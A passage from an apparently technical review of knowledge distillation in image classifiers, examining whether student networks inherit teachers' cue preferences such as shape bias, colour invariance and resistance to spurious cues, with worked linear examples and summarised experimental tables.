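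Any two weights that add up to 4 fit the photographs equally well, so the photographs do not determine $a-b$, the score for the repainted cat. That difference depends entirely on the student's weights before training. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its input, and the two inputs are always equal, so both weights change by the same amount. A student that starts with both weights at 0 ends with 2 and 2, and has no preference. A student that starts with 0 for shape and 2 for texture ends with 1 and 3, and still prefers texture by the same margin.

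Phuong and Lampert (2019), in *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation*, proved a general version of this for linear students whose weights start at zero. *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) extends it to any starting weights $w_0$. If the teacher's weights are $w_*$, the student's weights end at

$$\hat{w} = w_0 + P_X(w_* - w_0)$$

where $P_X$ keeps only the part of the gap between teacher and student that lies in directions the training inputs span. The rest of the gap stays as it was.

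Phuong and Lampert also showed that the student recovers the teacher's weights exactly once there are at least as many training points as input dimensions. This result depends on the training data varying in every direction. If shape and texture always agree, even a million photographs span only one direction, and adding more would not help. Phuong and Lampert also measure success by the chance that teacher and student disagree on a new example of the same kind as the training data, and the student with weights 1 and 3 never disagrees with its teacher on such examples.

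If we add a photograph with a shape value of 1 and a texture value of 0.5, perhaps a cat whose fur is slightly out of focus, the teacher's score is 3.5 and that student's is 2.5. Only the weights 3 and 1 give both 4 for the sharp cat and 3.5 for the blurred one, so a student that matches the teacher's scores exactly must now share its preference. Matching the true label doesn't require this, because both scores are positive and both networks answer "cat". A teacher with weights 1 and 3 would give all these photographs the same hard labels as the teacher with weights 3 and 1, so the choice between these teachers could not affect a student trained on the hard labels.

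Soft labels should therefore carry more of a cue preference than hard labels, but the preference may appear only as small differences in probability. If the usual two-class formula converts the score to a probability, the blurred cat's soft label is 0.971 from the teacher and 0.924 from the student with the wrong weights. With a texture value of 0.95 instead of 0.5, the probabilities would be 0.981 and 0.979. A student could come that close to its teacher and stop improving while still preferring texture. Training images in which the cues vary widely and independently should help, as should a high weight on the teacher term.

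A student that matches its teacher perfectly on varied images may still not inherit the teacher's cue preference if it cannot easily compute the feature the teacher relies on. Suppose the student has no shape value but has a colour value, which equals the shape value in every training photograph, including the blurred one. With a weight of 3 on colour and 1 on texture, it reproduces all the teacher's scores on those photographs. The repainted cat has an elephant's colour and texture, so the student scores it −4 and answers "elephant".

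### Recovering the teacher's decision boundary

Ojha and colleagues make a similar argument about the decision boundary, the surface in image space where a classifier's answer changes. A linear teacher with $m$ inputs has $m+1$ unknowns, its $m$ weights and one bias term. Each image on which the student matches the teacher's score gives one linear equation, so $m+1$ independent images determine the teacher's weights and bias. True labels require only that each score fall on the right side of zero. These are inequalities, and many boundaries satisfy them. A hard label indicates only which side of the boundary an image is on, while a soft label also indicates how far away it is.

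The proof does not extend to deep networks. A deep network's score is not a linear function of its weights, and a student with millions of weights can match the teacher on every training image and still classify other images differently. A smaller student may be unable to represent the teacher's decision boundary. The usual loss also includes a term for the true labels, so a student that minimizes it may not match the teacher exactly.

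Ojha and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with a small convolutional teacher trained on three versions of the MNIST handwritten digits: the original grey ones, digits on coloured backgrounds, and digits pasted onto patches of natural photographs (MNIST-M). The students had the same architecture but trained only on the grey digits. To compare two networks, Ojha and colleagues drew three images at random and measured how much the networks' predictions overlapped across the plane of images passing through them. An overlap of 1 means identical predictions. The table gives averages over 50 planes.

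| Similarity to the teacher's boundary | Independent student | Logit matching | Feature matching (Hint) | Contrastive distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey digits | 0.911 | 0.934 | 0.932 | 0.906 |
| Coloured backgrounds | 0.416 | 0.671 | 0.798 | 0.473 |
| Natural backgrounds | 0.469 | 0.587 | 0.654 | 0.486 |

On coloured backgrounds, which no student had seen, logit matching closed 44% of the gap between the independent student and the teacher, and Hint closed 65%. On natural backgrounds, they closed 22% and 35%. Contrastive distillation closed 10% of the gap on coloured backgrounds and 3% on natural ones, and it did slightly worse than no distillation on the grey digits. The table has no margins of error, so small differences, such as the one on the grey digits, mean little.

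The large differences are good evidence that a teacher's responses to one kind of image can shape a student's responses to another. They are weaker evidence about cue preference, because the grey digits the students trained on contain no rival cue and so could not have taught them to use background colour instead of the strokes. The two networks also have the same architecture, so the student can compute the teacher's features.

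In their test of invariance to colour on ImageNet, a rival cue was available. The teacher, a ResNet-50 trained on randomly recoloured photographs, gave a photograph and its recoloured copy the same label 92.5% of the time. A ResNet-18 trained independently did so 71.3% of the time, compared with 82.1% after logit matching and 79.5% after contrastive distillation, although no student had trained on recoloured photographs. Logit matching closed about half the gap, probably because colour varies a good deal among photographs of one class, so ordinary photographs contain many of the independent variations that the linear argument requires. Texture may be a less favourable case because it varies less within some classes, such as cats, most of which have fur.

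Hint transferred little colour invariance when it matched a middle layer, and more as Ojha and colleagues moved the match to deeper layers. In the small MNIST network, Hint matched the last convolutional layer, which may be why it did so well there.

They also checked whether a student can match its teacher's outputs while computing them differently. They compared the teacher's and student's activations at seven depths on 100 ImageNet images. A ResNet-18 that matched a ResNet-50's logits had inner layers more like the teacher's than an independent ResNet-18 did. When the teacher was a Swin transformer, the student became more accurate and its outputs became more like the teacher's, but its inner layers were about as different from the teacher's as the independent student's were.

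In *What Do Students Learn?*, Kang and Kim (2026) counted individual features. They trained 20 independent ResNet-18s, 20 distilled ResNet-18s and 20 ResNet-152 teachers on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They extracted the main directions of variation in each network's last hidden layer and treated directions that were correlated across networks as the same feature. The distilled students shared 170 features with the teachers, and the independent students shared 96. On average, an independent student used about 71 features per image, a distilled student about 60 and a teacher about 59.

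These results show that logit matching can strongly influence the internal features of a student from the same family as its teacher, but not that the student uses the same cues. Kang and Kim grouped features by their correlation on ordinary photographs, where a detector of cat outlines and a detector of cat fur respond to much the same images, so the two could easily count as one feature.

### Students whose training images contain a planted cue

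Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by adding an artificial cue to the images, because they then know exactly when the cue agrees with the class and can later remove or change it.

Chormai, Müller and Montavon (2026), in *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation*, distilled ordinary ImageNet networks into smaller students that only had to distinguish five wading birds, such as flamingos and spoonbills. They pasted a handwritten digit into a corner of each training image, with one digit for each species. The digits in the test images were random. The teachers had never learned to use the digits and classified 97 to 100% of the test images correctly. During training, the students could match the teachers by recognising either the bird or the digit.

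The table shows the students' test accuracy when none, half or all of the images had a digit. Guessing would give 20%. SubDistill is a form of feature matching. At each of four layers, it finds the part of the teacher's activations that matters most for the five birds and trains the student to reproduce it.

| Teacher → student | Logit matching: none / half / all | SubDistill: none / half / all |
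|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 → smaller ResNet-18 | 90.8 / 83.9 / 45.6 | 93.6 / 91.7 / 86.4 |
| WideResNet-101 → MobileNetV4 | 90.0 / 62.7 / 32.0 | 96.8 / 92.7 / 66.9 |
| ViT → EfficientFormerV2 | 91.9 / 72.7 / 24.0 | 96.4 / 92.1 / 58.3 |

With a digit in every training image, logit matching produced students that relied mostly on a cue their teachers did not use. These students are real-network counterparts of the student with weights 1 and 3. The loss was smallest when teacher and student were both ResNets. Matching inner layers did not solve the problem by itself, since three other methods that did so reached only 52 to 62% for the ResNet pair and 24 to 31% for the other two pairs. Chormai and colleagues also covered parts of each image to test which ones the predictions depended on. When every training image had a digit, SubDistill was the only method they compared in this way that gave students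 whose dependence on the different parts correlated positively with the teacher's.

Chormai and colleagues gave every method an advantage by using validation images with random digits to decide when to stop training and how much weight to give the inner layers, which someone unaware of the planted cue could not have done. They also trained no students on the true labels alone, so their results show that the teacher's soft labels failed to protect the students from the cue, but not whether those labels helped a little.

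In *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?*, Wu, Lubana and colleagues (2024) varied the cues available to the teacher as well as the student. They call a cue a "mechanism" of a model if the model's answer stays the same whenever that cue is fixed, even if the other cues change. By their definition, distillation succeeds if the teacher and student respond in the same way to changes in one cue at a time. This is stricter than agreement on ordinary test images and close to what a cue-conflict test measures.

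Their images, called dominoes, join a small colour photograph from CIFAR-10 to a picture of clothing from Fashion-MNIST. The photograph also contains a box of random pixels. The photograph, the clothing and the position of the box can each indicate the class or not, so there are seven possible datasets with at least one useful cue. Wu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 teachers on each dataset, distilled them into ResNet-18 students on each dataset, and tested the students on each. This gave 343 combinations per method, and they ran each one three times. The loss had no term for the true labels, so the students learned only from the teacher.

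When the box indicated the class for both teacher and student, students trained by logit matching learned to use it with nearly 100% accuracy and largely ignored the photograph and the clothing. The teachers had the same weakness, so this does not by itself show that distillation failed. More tellingly, a student could learn to use the clothing from a teacher that had never learned to use it. If the clothing agreed with the box in the student's images, a teacher that recognised the box gave the right soft labels, and the student could learn to predict those labels from the clothing. In the same way, a shape-biased teacher's correct answers for photographs of cats could train a student to detect fur.

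A second task used strings of bits instead of images. Under the hard rule, one part of the string selects another part, and the label is whether the selected part contains an odd or even number of ones. In some share of the training strings, a few extra bits give the same answer more easily. The teacher had learned only the hard rule, and its students learned it too unless the extra bits gave the answer in every one of their training strings. The larger the share of strings with this easy cue, the longer the hard rule took to learn, both in simple networks and in a small transformer.

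This pattern resembles that of the two-cue example, where a single blurred cat was enough in principle. Here, the time a student needs also depends on how many such examples there are. A student that trains for a fixed number of passes may stop before it has learned the harder cue. Texture is plausibly the easier cue for a convolutional network, though neither task shows that.

### Matching how the teacher's output changes

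Logit matching compares two networks' outputs at the training images. Jacobian matching also compares how the outputs would change if the image changed slightly. The Jacobian contains these rates of change, one for each pair of class and pixel, and the method adds the squared difference between the teacher's and student's Jacobians to the loss. In the two-cue example, the teacher's score changes by 3 per unit of shape and 1 per unit of texture. Matching the Jacobian at a single ordinary photograph would therefore give the student the same weights as the teacher, even if shape and texture always agreed.

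Srinivas and Fleuret (2018), in *Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching*, trained a nine-layer teacher on all of CIFAR-100 and four-layer students on subsets of it. Students that matched both the teacher's activations and Jacobians were the most accurate when data were scarce, but with plenty of data it was often better to leave the Jacobians out.

A similar method, which needs no derivatives, trains the student on slightly noisy copies of each image. *Diversity Matters When Learning From Ensembles* (2021) explains, following Srinivas and Fleuret, that the average distillation loss over these copies is approximately the ordinary loss plus a term for the mismatch between Jacobians. The noise supplies some of the independent variation that the photographs lack, but varying the pixels slightly is different from varying the cues. Two networks can respond alike to every tiny change in a photograph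 and still respond differently to a large, coordinated change to many pixels, such as changing a cat's outline into an elephant's.

In Wu and colleagues' dominoes experiment, Jacobian matching had a small benefit over logit matching. It made students somewhat less likely to pick up cues found only in their own data, and more likely to pick up cues found only in the teacher's data. These effects were clearest when the two datasets had little in common. However, the mismatch between the teacher's and student's probabilities fell when their data were identical but rose when the data differed. Jacobian matching had a stronger effect with the bit strings, and students learned the hard rule in fewer steps.

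Contrastive distillation gave the lowest overall mismatch between teacher and student and strongly reduced the use of the box, especially when the box indicated the class for only one of the two networks. However, it lowered accuracy by around 40%. Wu and colleagues stopped all training after a fixed number of passes and think longer training might recover the lost accuracy. Some of the apparent resistance to the box may be slower learning, since contrastive students used the box and the clothing less even when these were valid cues for both teacher and student. Wu and colleagues also warn against generalising from their datasets.

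### Teachers trained to avoid a misleading cue

A third kind of test starts from a debiased teacher, one whose training discouraged it from using a known misleading cue. In the Waterbirds dataset, about 95% of the training pictures show waterbirds against water or landbirds against land. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the task is to recognise blond hair, and very few of the blond people are men. The usual score is worst-group accuracy, a network's accuracy on the combination of class and misleading cue where it does worst.

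Lee and Lee (2023), in *Debiased Distillation by Transplanting the Last Layer*, distilled debiased ResNet-50 teachers into ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 students, using the original, biased training images. Each figure in the table is the average of three runs, except the teacher's.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Independent student | 33.8 | 44.1 |
| Logit matching, half the weight on true labels | 67.9 | 62.0 |
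| Logit matching, no true labels | 84.9 | 84.4 |
| Debiased teacher | 90.8 | 90.7 |

Logit matching closed 60% of the gap on Waterbirds and 38% on CelebA with half the weight on the true labels, and 90% and 86% without the true labels. This is the most encouraging result among the planted-cue tests, and it fits the two-cue example well. In 95% of the Waterbirds pictures, the background predicts the true label as well as the bird does, but a student that relies on the background incurs a higher loss against the teacher's soft labels. However, Waterbirds contains some pictures in which the cues conflict, whereas ImageNet probably contains few photographs in which shape and texture indicate different classes. A shape-biased teacher would therefore have to rely more on subtler variation to pass on its preference.

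Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025), in *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion from a much larger set of experiments. They used two image datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA, and two language datasets, MNLI and QQP. The task in MNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and in QQP it is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. Misleading cues in the language datasets include negation words and words shared by the two sentences. They used five sizes each of ResNet and ViT for images and of BERT and T5 for text, and repeated every experiment with three random seeds.

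They compared standard training with eight debiasing methods. The three for images work quite differently from one another:

- σ-Damp rescales the loss by a temperature, because the usual loss encourages networks to favour shortcuts.
- DeepFeatReweight retrains only the last layer, on data in which all groups are equally common.
- PerSampleGrad trains a biased network first and uses the size of its gradients to decide how often each picture should appear in later training.

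Several of the language methods train a deliberately biased model and then reduce the main model's reliance on what the biased one learned. Others try to separate misleading from useful information in the model's internal representation of a sentence.

Students usually did worse than their teachers on both ordinary and difficult test data (for images, difficult data means the worst group). The difference, averaged over datasets and networks, was 5.1 points on ordinary data and 7.3 points on difficult data. Distilled students differed from the same networks trained without a teacher by an average of only 1.4 points on ordinary data and 0.7 points on difficult data. Distillation tended to improve accuracy on ordinary data but barely changed it on difficult data, so the gap between the two widened.

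On the image datasets, the outcome depended on the sizes of the teacher and student. The smallest students of the second-largest teachers scored 7.5 points lower in worst-group accuracy than equally small networks debiased without a teacher. When teacher and student were the same size, the change ranged from a loss of 2.3 points to a gain of 0.5. Larger teachers did not reliably produce more robust students, and they sometimes made very small students less robust. Results also varied with the debiasing method, and two of the language methods were particularly sensitive to network size and random seed.

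The contrast with Lee and Lee's results is smaller than it first appears, because the two studies use different controls. Lee and Lee's control was a student trained without a teacher or any debiasing, so a teacher could add a great deal. Cheng and colleagues' control already used the debiasing method, so their comparison measures only what a teacher adds to that method. Lee and Lee also report a comparable student, a ResNet-18 debiased without a teacher by giving more weight to pictures that a first network had misclassified. It reached 80.5% on the worst group of Waterbirds, which is better than logit matching with half the weight on the true labels and only a little worse than logit matching without them. A debiased teacher can pass on much of its cue preference, but training the student directly against the misleading cue may do nearly as well.

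Cheng and colleagues tried three remedies and measured how much each reduced the differences between teacher and student.

| Average difference between teacher and student | Ordinary data | Difficult data | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logit matching | 5.1 | 7.3 | 12.7 |
| Better or more balanced training data | 2.3 | 5.4 | 8.2 |
| Distillation in steps, through networks of intermediate size | 3.6 | 5.9 | 9.9 |
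| Student starts from the teacher's weights | 4.7 | 6.5 | 11.5 |

The last column is hard to reconcile with the other two. If the gap is ordinary accuracy minus accuracy on difficult data, average differences of 5.1 and 7.3 points can change it by at most 12.4 points on average. However, the remedies rank in the same order in all three columns, and that order is probably more reliable than the exact sizes. Better data helped most, as the two-cue example would suggest, because balanced groups break the link between the misleading cue and the class.

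In earlier work, Lee and Lee changed the images without balancing anything. They gave the student a copy of the teacher's last layer and trained the student's other layers to match the teacher's features on ImageNet photographs, where birds and backgrounds do not follow the Waterbirds rule. The student's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 82.1%, although distillation used no Waterbirds images.

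## Teachers trained on stylized images

Two groups have distilled the ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues trained on stylized images. Ojha and colleagues used a smaller convolutional network as the student, and Naseer and colleagues used a transformer. Both groups trained their students on ordinary photographs. The students moved somewhat towards the teacher, but closed less than half the gap in every case.

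### A convolutional student

Ojha and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 student on standard ImageNet, so it never saw a stylized image. They tried logit matching, feature matching (Hint) and contrastive distillation, each with a lower and a higher weight on the teacher's part of the loss, and trained two students with different random seeds in each setting. The table adds the share of the gap in shape bias that each student closed.

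| | Shape bias | Gap closed | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stylized teacher | 0.81 | | 60.18 |
| Independent student | 0.21 | | 70.04 |
| Logit matching, lower weight | 0.26 | 8% | 70.65 |
| Logit matching, higher weight | 0.50 | 48% | 61.45 |
| Hint, lower weight | 0.22 | 2% | 70.45 |
| Hint, higher weight | 0.24 | 5% | 68.82 |
| Contrastive, lower weight | 0.24 | 5% | 69.96 |
| Contrastive, higher weight | 0.25 | 7% | 69.56 |

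The rise to 0.50 is much too large to be noise, because the margins across the two runs are 0.02 or less in every setting and the limited number of test images adds an error of only a few hundredths. The rise to 0.26 is probably real too. The contrastive students' gains of 0.03 and 0.04 are less certain, and the lightly weighted Hint student is indistinguishable from the independent one.

The published loss weights for logit matching look reversed. Ojha and colleagues list $\gamma=0.1$ and $\alpha=0.9$ for the "lower" setting and $\gamma=0.9$ and $\alpha=0.1$ for the "higher" one. But in their loss formula $\gamma$ multiplies the true-label term and $\alpha$ multiplies the teacher term, so the "lower" setting would give the teacher nine times the weight of the labels. The accuracies suggest that the error is in the list, not the results. The student with a shape bias of 0.50 lost almost nine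 points of accuracy, falling to within 1.3 points of the teacher, and training mostly on true labels would not explain that drop. If the listed weights are reversed, this student was trained with 90% of the weight on the teacher term, and the student with a shape bias of 0.26 with 10%.

"Higher" also means something different for each method. The balance between teacher and labels changed by a factor of 81 for logit matching and the weight by a factor of 500 for Hint, but the weight for contrastive distillation only rose from 0.8 to 1.2. Contrastive distillation might therefore transfer much more than 7% of the gap with a larger weight. Hint improved little even with a heavy weight. For Hint, Ojha and colleagues matched the features after the second residual block, about halfway up the network. Matching deeper features had transferred more colour invariance, but they did not repeat that comparison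 for shape bias.

Ojha and colleagues call the inherited property "texture invariance", which is too strong, because a student with a shape bias of 0.50 still names the texture as often as the shape. They also report only the ratio, so the student may have reached 0.50 by losing sensitivity to texture, as Kim and colleagues warn, without recognising any more shapes. This is a serious possibility because the heavily weighted student became much worse at classifying ordinary photographs. There is evidence, though, that the teacher's increase was real. Geirhos and colleagues found that the teacher also chose the shape more often than an ordinary ResNet-50 on plain silhouettes filled with texture, which involve no style transfer.

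A ResNet-18 distilled just as heavily from an ordinary ResNet-50 would have been a useful further control. Ojha and colleagues ran a control of this kind for colour invariance but not for shape bias. The closest substitute is their set of students distilled from a vision transformer. Those students' shape bias stayed between 0.20 and 0.22, so soft labels evidently do not always raise shape bias. However, they were trained with a low weight on the teacher's outputs, so they provide little evidence about heavy distillation.

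### Why the teacher's mistakes may matter

The heavily weighted student inherited more of the teacher's lower accuracy than of its shape bias. Its accuracy was 8.6 points below the independent student's, which is 87% of the 9.9-point gap between the independent student and the teacher. It closed 48% of the gap in shape bias.

The two-cue example suggests a reason. A close-up photograph of a cat may show plenty of fur and almost no outline. A teacher that has learned to disregard texture may be unsure about the picture or classify it wrongly. If the teacher is unsure, a student that has to match it must be unsure too, and the simplest way to achieve this is to give fur less weight. A student that mostly follows the true label, "cat", learns to give fur more weight, because recognising it lowers the student's loss.

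If this is right, much of the stylized teacher's cue preference appears in its outputs on photographs it misclassifies, and a student cannot learn the preference in full without also learning some of the errors. One could test this by distilling only on photographs that the teacher classifies correctly and checking whether the student's shape bias still rises. Ojha and colleagues did not run this test. Their lightly weighted student does suggest that a small gain in shape bias need not lower accuracy. It gained 0.05 in shape bias and was 0.6 points more accurate than the independent student, even though its teacher was ten points less accurate than either. Ten extra passes through the training data may account for part of that improvement.

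### A transformer student with two outputs

Naseer and colleagues did their 2021 experiment with two sizes of DeiT, a family of vision transformers designed to learn from ImageNet without a larger dataset. DeiT-T has about 5 million parameters and DeiT-S has 22 million.

DeiT cuts a picture into 196 patches and represents each one by a vector, called a token. It then adds a class token, which starts out the same for every picture and gathers information from the patches through attention, layer after layer. A final output layer turns the class token into class probabilities. For distillation, DeiT adds another token of this kind. It passes through the same layers as the class token but has an output layer of its own, and it learns from the teacher instead of the true labels. With $\lambda$ for the teacher's share, the loss is

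$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{label}}(z_{\text{class}}) + \lambda\,L_{\text{teacher}}(z_{\text{shape}})$$

Naseer and colleagues used the ResNet-50 trained on stylized images as the teacher and called the added token the shape token. The ResNet-18 experiment trained one set of logits to match both the labels and the teacher. This model has separate logits for each, so the two objectives compete only in the layers that the tokens share.

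Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues explain in their code's notes that the distilled students trained on natural ImageNet and that only the teacher trained on stylized images. The paper's table could suggest otherwise, because it lists the students among models "trained on SIN".

Measuring how much the students gained requires the shape bias of the plain DeiT networks, which the paper gives only in a graph. The accuracies and shape biases in the "plain" rows below therefore come from *Exploring Corruption Robustness* (Morrison, Gilby and colleagues, 2021), which tested the published DeiT networks on the same cue-conflict images. The other figures come from Naseer and colleagues.

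| Network | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Shape bias | Overlap with object (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-T, plain | 71.9 | 0.29 | 32.2 |
| DeiT-T, distilled, class token | 71.8 | 0.35 | 40.0 |
| DeiT-T, distilled, shape token | 63.4 | 0.44 | 42.2 |
| DeiT-T, trained on stylized images | 40.5 | 0.87 | 29.4 |
| DeiT-S, plain | 79.7 | 0.38 | 29.2 |
| DeiT-S, distilled, class token | 75.3 | 0.39 | 42.0 |
| DeiT-S, distilled, shape token | 67.7 | 0.47 | 42.4 |
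| DeiT-S, trained on stylized images | 52.5 | 0.93 | 37.5 |

Measured from these baselines, the shape token closed 28% of the shape-bias gap to the teacher in DeiT-T and 20% in DeiT-S. The class token, which is the output normally used, closed 11% and 2%. In DeiT-S, the class token therefore has almost the same shape bias as a network trained without a stylized teacher, but is over four points less accurate.

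Shape bias measurements vary between papers, so the baselines call for some caution. Morrison and colleagues measured 26.2% for ResNet-50 and 29.8% for AlexNet, while Geirhos and colleagues measured 22.1% and 42.9%. These differences of 4 and 13 points on nominally the same test are as large as most of the gains here. The plain networks may also have trained for longer than the distilled ones, or with different augmentation, which is one possible explanation for the lower accuracy of DeiT-S's class token.

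A comparison inside each network avoids both problems. The class token and the shape token were trained on the same photographs, passed through the same layers and were evaluated on the same test. The shape token's shape bias is 0.09 higher than the class token's in DeiT-T and 0.08 higher in DeiT-S. Naseer and colleagues give no margins of error for these modest differences, but the differences have the same direction and almost the same size in both networks.

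Morrison and colleagues also tested published DeiT networks distilled from an ordinary convolutional teacher. Compared with training without a teacher, distillation raised shape bias slightly in DeiT-T, from 29.4% to 31.1%, and lowered it slightly in DeiT-S, from 38.3% to 36.7%. This comparison is close to the control that the ResNet-18 experiment lacks, and it makes the stylized teacher the likely cause of the shape token's higher score. The match is imperfect because a distilled DeiT normally averages the outputs of its two tokens when tested.

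Training directly on stylized images raised shape bias far more than learning from a teacher trained on them. DeiT-S trained directly reached 0.93, above the teacher's own 0.81. Some of that may come from familiarity with style transfer, which was also used to make the test images. Still, a limit in the student's architecture probably does not explain why the shape token reached only 0.47. More likely, the teacher's predictions on ordinary photographs convey only part of its preference for shape, or the shared layers are too useful for predicting the true labels to change much. Ojha and colleagues did not train a ResNet-18 directly on stylized images, so it is unknown how high a network of that size could score.

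The last column of the table comes from a test without cue conflict. Naseer and colleagues took the patches that a token attended to most in photographs from another dataset, PASCAL VOC, and compared them with the object's true outline. The score is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. Both tokens of the distilled networks matched the object's outline much better than the plain networks did. The class token of DeiT-S improved from 29.2% to 42.0%, although its shape bias hardly changed, so the teacher affected the shared layers as well as the shape token.

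This score is not a second measurement of shape preference, because the DeiT-T trained on stylized images has a shape bias of 0.87 yet followed objects less well than the plain DeiT-T. Naseer and colleagues also do not report the score for a DeiT distilled from an ordinary convolutional network, so the improvement may come from having a convolutional teacher of any kind.

### Two cue preferences in one network

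The distilled DeiT-S has no single shape bias, because shape bias describes how an output uses the network's features, and its two outputs can use the same features differently. For the cat with elephant skin, the class token may predict "elephant" and the shape token "cat". Shape bias is 0.39 at one output and 0.47 at the other, and the average of the two outputs would probably have a third value.

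A student whose usual output still prefers texture may have learned shape features that another output could use, and testing only the usual output would miss them. A report of a distilled DeiT's shape bias is therefore incomplete unless it names the token measured. In DeiT-S, distillation closed about a fifth of the gap in shape bias between student and teacher when measured at the shape token, but almost none of it at the class token.

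Naseer and colleagues make the stronger claim that a single transformer can have a high shape bias and a high texture bias at once. Their numbers do not quite support this, because they show one strong and one weaker preference for texture. The shape token is so called because of its teacher, but with shape biases of 0.44 and 0.47, its predictions still match texture somewhat more often than shape.

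As further evidence that the class and distillation tokens hold different information, they computed the cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 when vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Averaged over the ImageNet validation photographs, it was 0.35 in DeiT-T and 0.68 in DeiT-S, compared with 0.96 and 0.94 in the ordinary distilled versions. But the stylized teacher misclassifies about four in ten photographs, so a token that imitates it has to differ from one that learns the true labels, whichever cues either uses. The similarity also does not track the difference in shape bias between the tokens, which is about the same in both models even though the tokens are much less similar in DeiT-T.

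Naseer and colleagues think that convolutional networks could not easily have two biases in this way, but they did not test a ResNet with two output layers on top of shared features. If the transformer has an advantage, it would be that its two tokens can gather different information from the first layer on.

### The cost in accuracy

All ten student outputs can be roughly compared because the teacher is the same. In the table's first column, 100% would mean that a student had become as inaccurate on ordinary photographs as the teacher, and a negative value means that it became more accurate than the baseline. The DeiT rows rely on Morrison and colleagues' baselines.

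| Student | Accuracy gap closed | Shape-bias gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, logit matching, higher weight | 87% | 48% |
| DeiT-T, shape token | 73% | 28% |
| DeiT-S, shape token | 61% | 20% |
| DeiT-S, class token | 22% | 2% |
| ResNet-18, Hint, higher weight | 12% | 5% |
| ResNet-18, contrastive, higher weight | 5% | 7% |
| DeiT-T, class token | 1% | 11% |
| ResNet-18, contrastive, lower weight | 1% | 5% |
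| ResNet-18, Hint, lower weight | −4% | 2% |
| ResNet-18, logit matching, lower weight | −6% | 8% |

The three outputs that gained the most shape bias also lost the most accuracy, in the same order. The other outputs show no clear pattern, and two students closed around a tenth of the gap in shape bias with almost no loss of accuracy. One would expect these results if the teacher's correct answers on ordinary photographs convey a little of its shape preference and its mistakes convey much more, but ten outputs from two architectures are too few to establish this.

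Neither group used a teacher trained on both stylized and ordinary images, which would be a useful comparison. Geirhos and colleagues trained such a network, and it was 74.6% accurate. Its students would have far fewer mistakes to copy than those of the network trained on stylized images alone, but its shape bias is also weaker.

The heavily distilled ResNet-18 classifies 61.45% of ordinary photographs correctly, and its teacher 60.18%. With those accuracies, their error consistency κ could be anywhere from about −0.64 to 0.97. It seems likely to be high, given how the student was trained, but neither group measured κ or any other overlap in errors between the stylized teacher and its students.

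Both experiments also use the same published teacher, which came from a single training run. Ojha and colleagues trained two students per setting, and Naseer and colleagues report one result for each network size. The students' designs date from 2020 or earlier, and Ojha and colleagues used a basic training recipe. Burgert and colleagues found that a more modern recipe makes a ResNet depend less on small local details, so an independent student trained that way might start closer to the teacher and have less to inherit. No later study appears to have repeated either experiment.

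There is also some doubt about what kind of shape preference this teacher can pass on. In *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?* (2023), Wen and colleagues tested this same published network and concluded that it relies on local shapes. If so, its students may learn to do the same without becoming any better at recognising whole objects. *The Shape of Events* (2026) compares a network trained partly on stylized images with a student whose teacher learned from an event camera, a sensor that records changes in brightness. The student also has a strong shape bias, but it relies on edges in a way that the stylized network does not.

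## Transformer teachers with convolutional students, and the reverse

The stylized ResNet-50 passed on some of its shape preference, but it misclassifies four in ten ordinary photographs. A vision transformer can prefer shape without stylized training and still classify photographs about as well as an ordinary ResNet-50. When Ojha and colleagues used one as the teacher, however, their student's shape bias hardly changed.

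### A vision transformer teaching ResNet-18

The teacher was ViT-B/32, a transformer that splits images into patches of 32 by 32 pixels. The teacher and students were trained on ordinary ImageNet, and each score is an average over two students.

| | Shape bias | Gap closed | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 teacher | 0.615 | | 75.91 |
| Independent ResNet-18 | 0.21 | | 70.04 |
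| Logit matching | 0.20 | −2% | 70.39 |
| Feature matching (Hint) | 0.22 | 2% | 70.59 |
| Contrastive distillation | 0.21 | 0% | 70.58 |

None of these differences in shape bias is larger than the noise. With the stylized teacher, Hint matched features about halfway up the network. Here it matched the transformer's last layer, with its 49 patches arranged in a 7 by 7 grid, to the last block of ResNet-18, which has a grid of the same size. Shape bias rose by only 0.01, even though this was the deepest match possible without including the output layer.

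Ojha and colleagues blame the difference in architecture. Attention and convolution build different assumptions into a network, and they think current distillation methods cannot overcome so large a difference. Their other tests show the same pattern. In one, they altered photographs imperceptibly until the teacher misclassified them, then counted how often the students misclassified them too. With a ResNet-50 teacher, logit matching raised this rate from 44.2% in the independent ResNet-18 to 52.0%. With the ViT teacher, the rate went from 21.9% to 21.6%.

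Colour invariance also transferred poorly. At one strength of recolouring, an independent ResNet-18's prediction stayed the same on 60.8% of photographs, compared with 75.3% for a student of the colour-invariant ResNet-50 and 62.5% for a student of Swin-Tiny, a small transformer.

### Comparing the inner layers

Logit matching, as described earlier, made a ResNet-18's inner layers more like those of a ResNet-50 teacher but not more like those of a Swin transformer. Ojha and colleagues measured this with centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let $X$ hold one network's activations at some layer, with a row for each image and a column for each unit, and let $Y$ hold the other network's. After subtracting each column's mean, the simplest version of CKA is

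$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score is near 1 if images that look alike to one network also look alike to the other, and near 0 if the two sets of resemblances are unrelated. The layers may have different widths, which makes the measure suitable for comparing a transformer with a ResNet.

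With the ResNet-50 teacher, logit matching raised the scores between corresponding depths more than Hint did. With the Swin-Tiny teacher, the scores stayed low everywhere except at the output layer, which the loss acts on directly.

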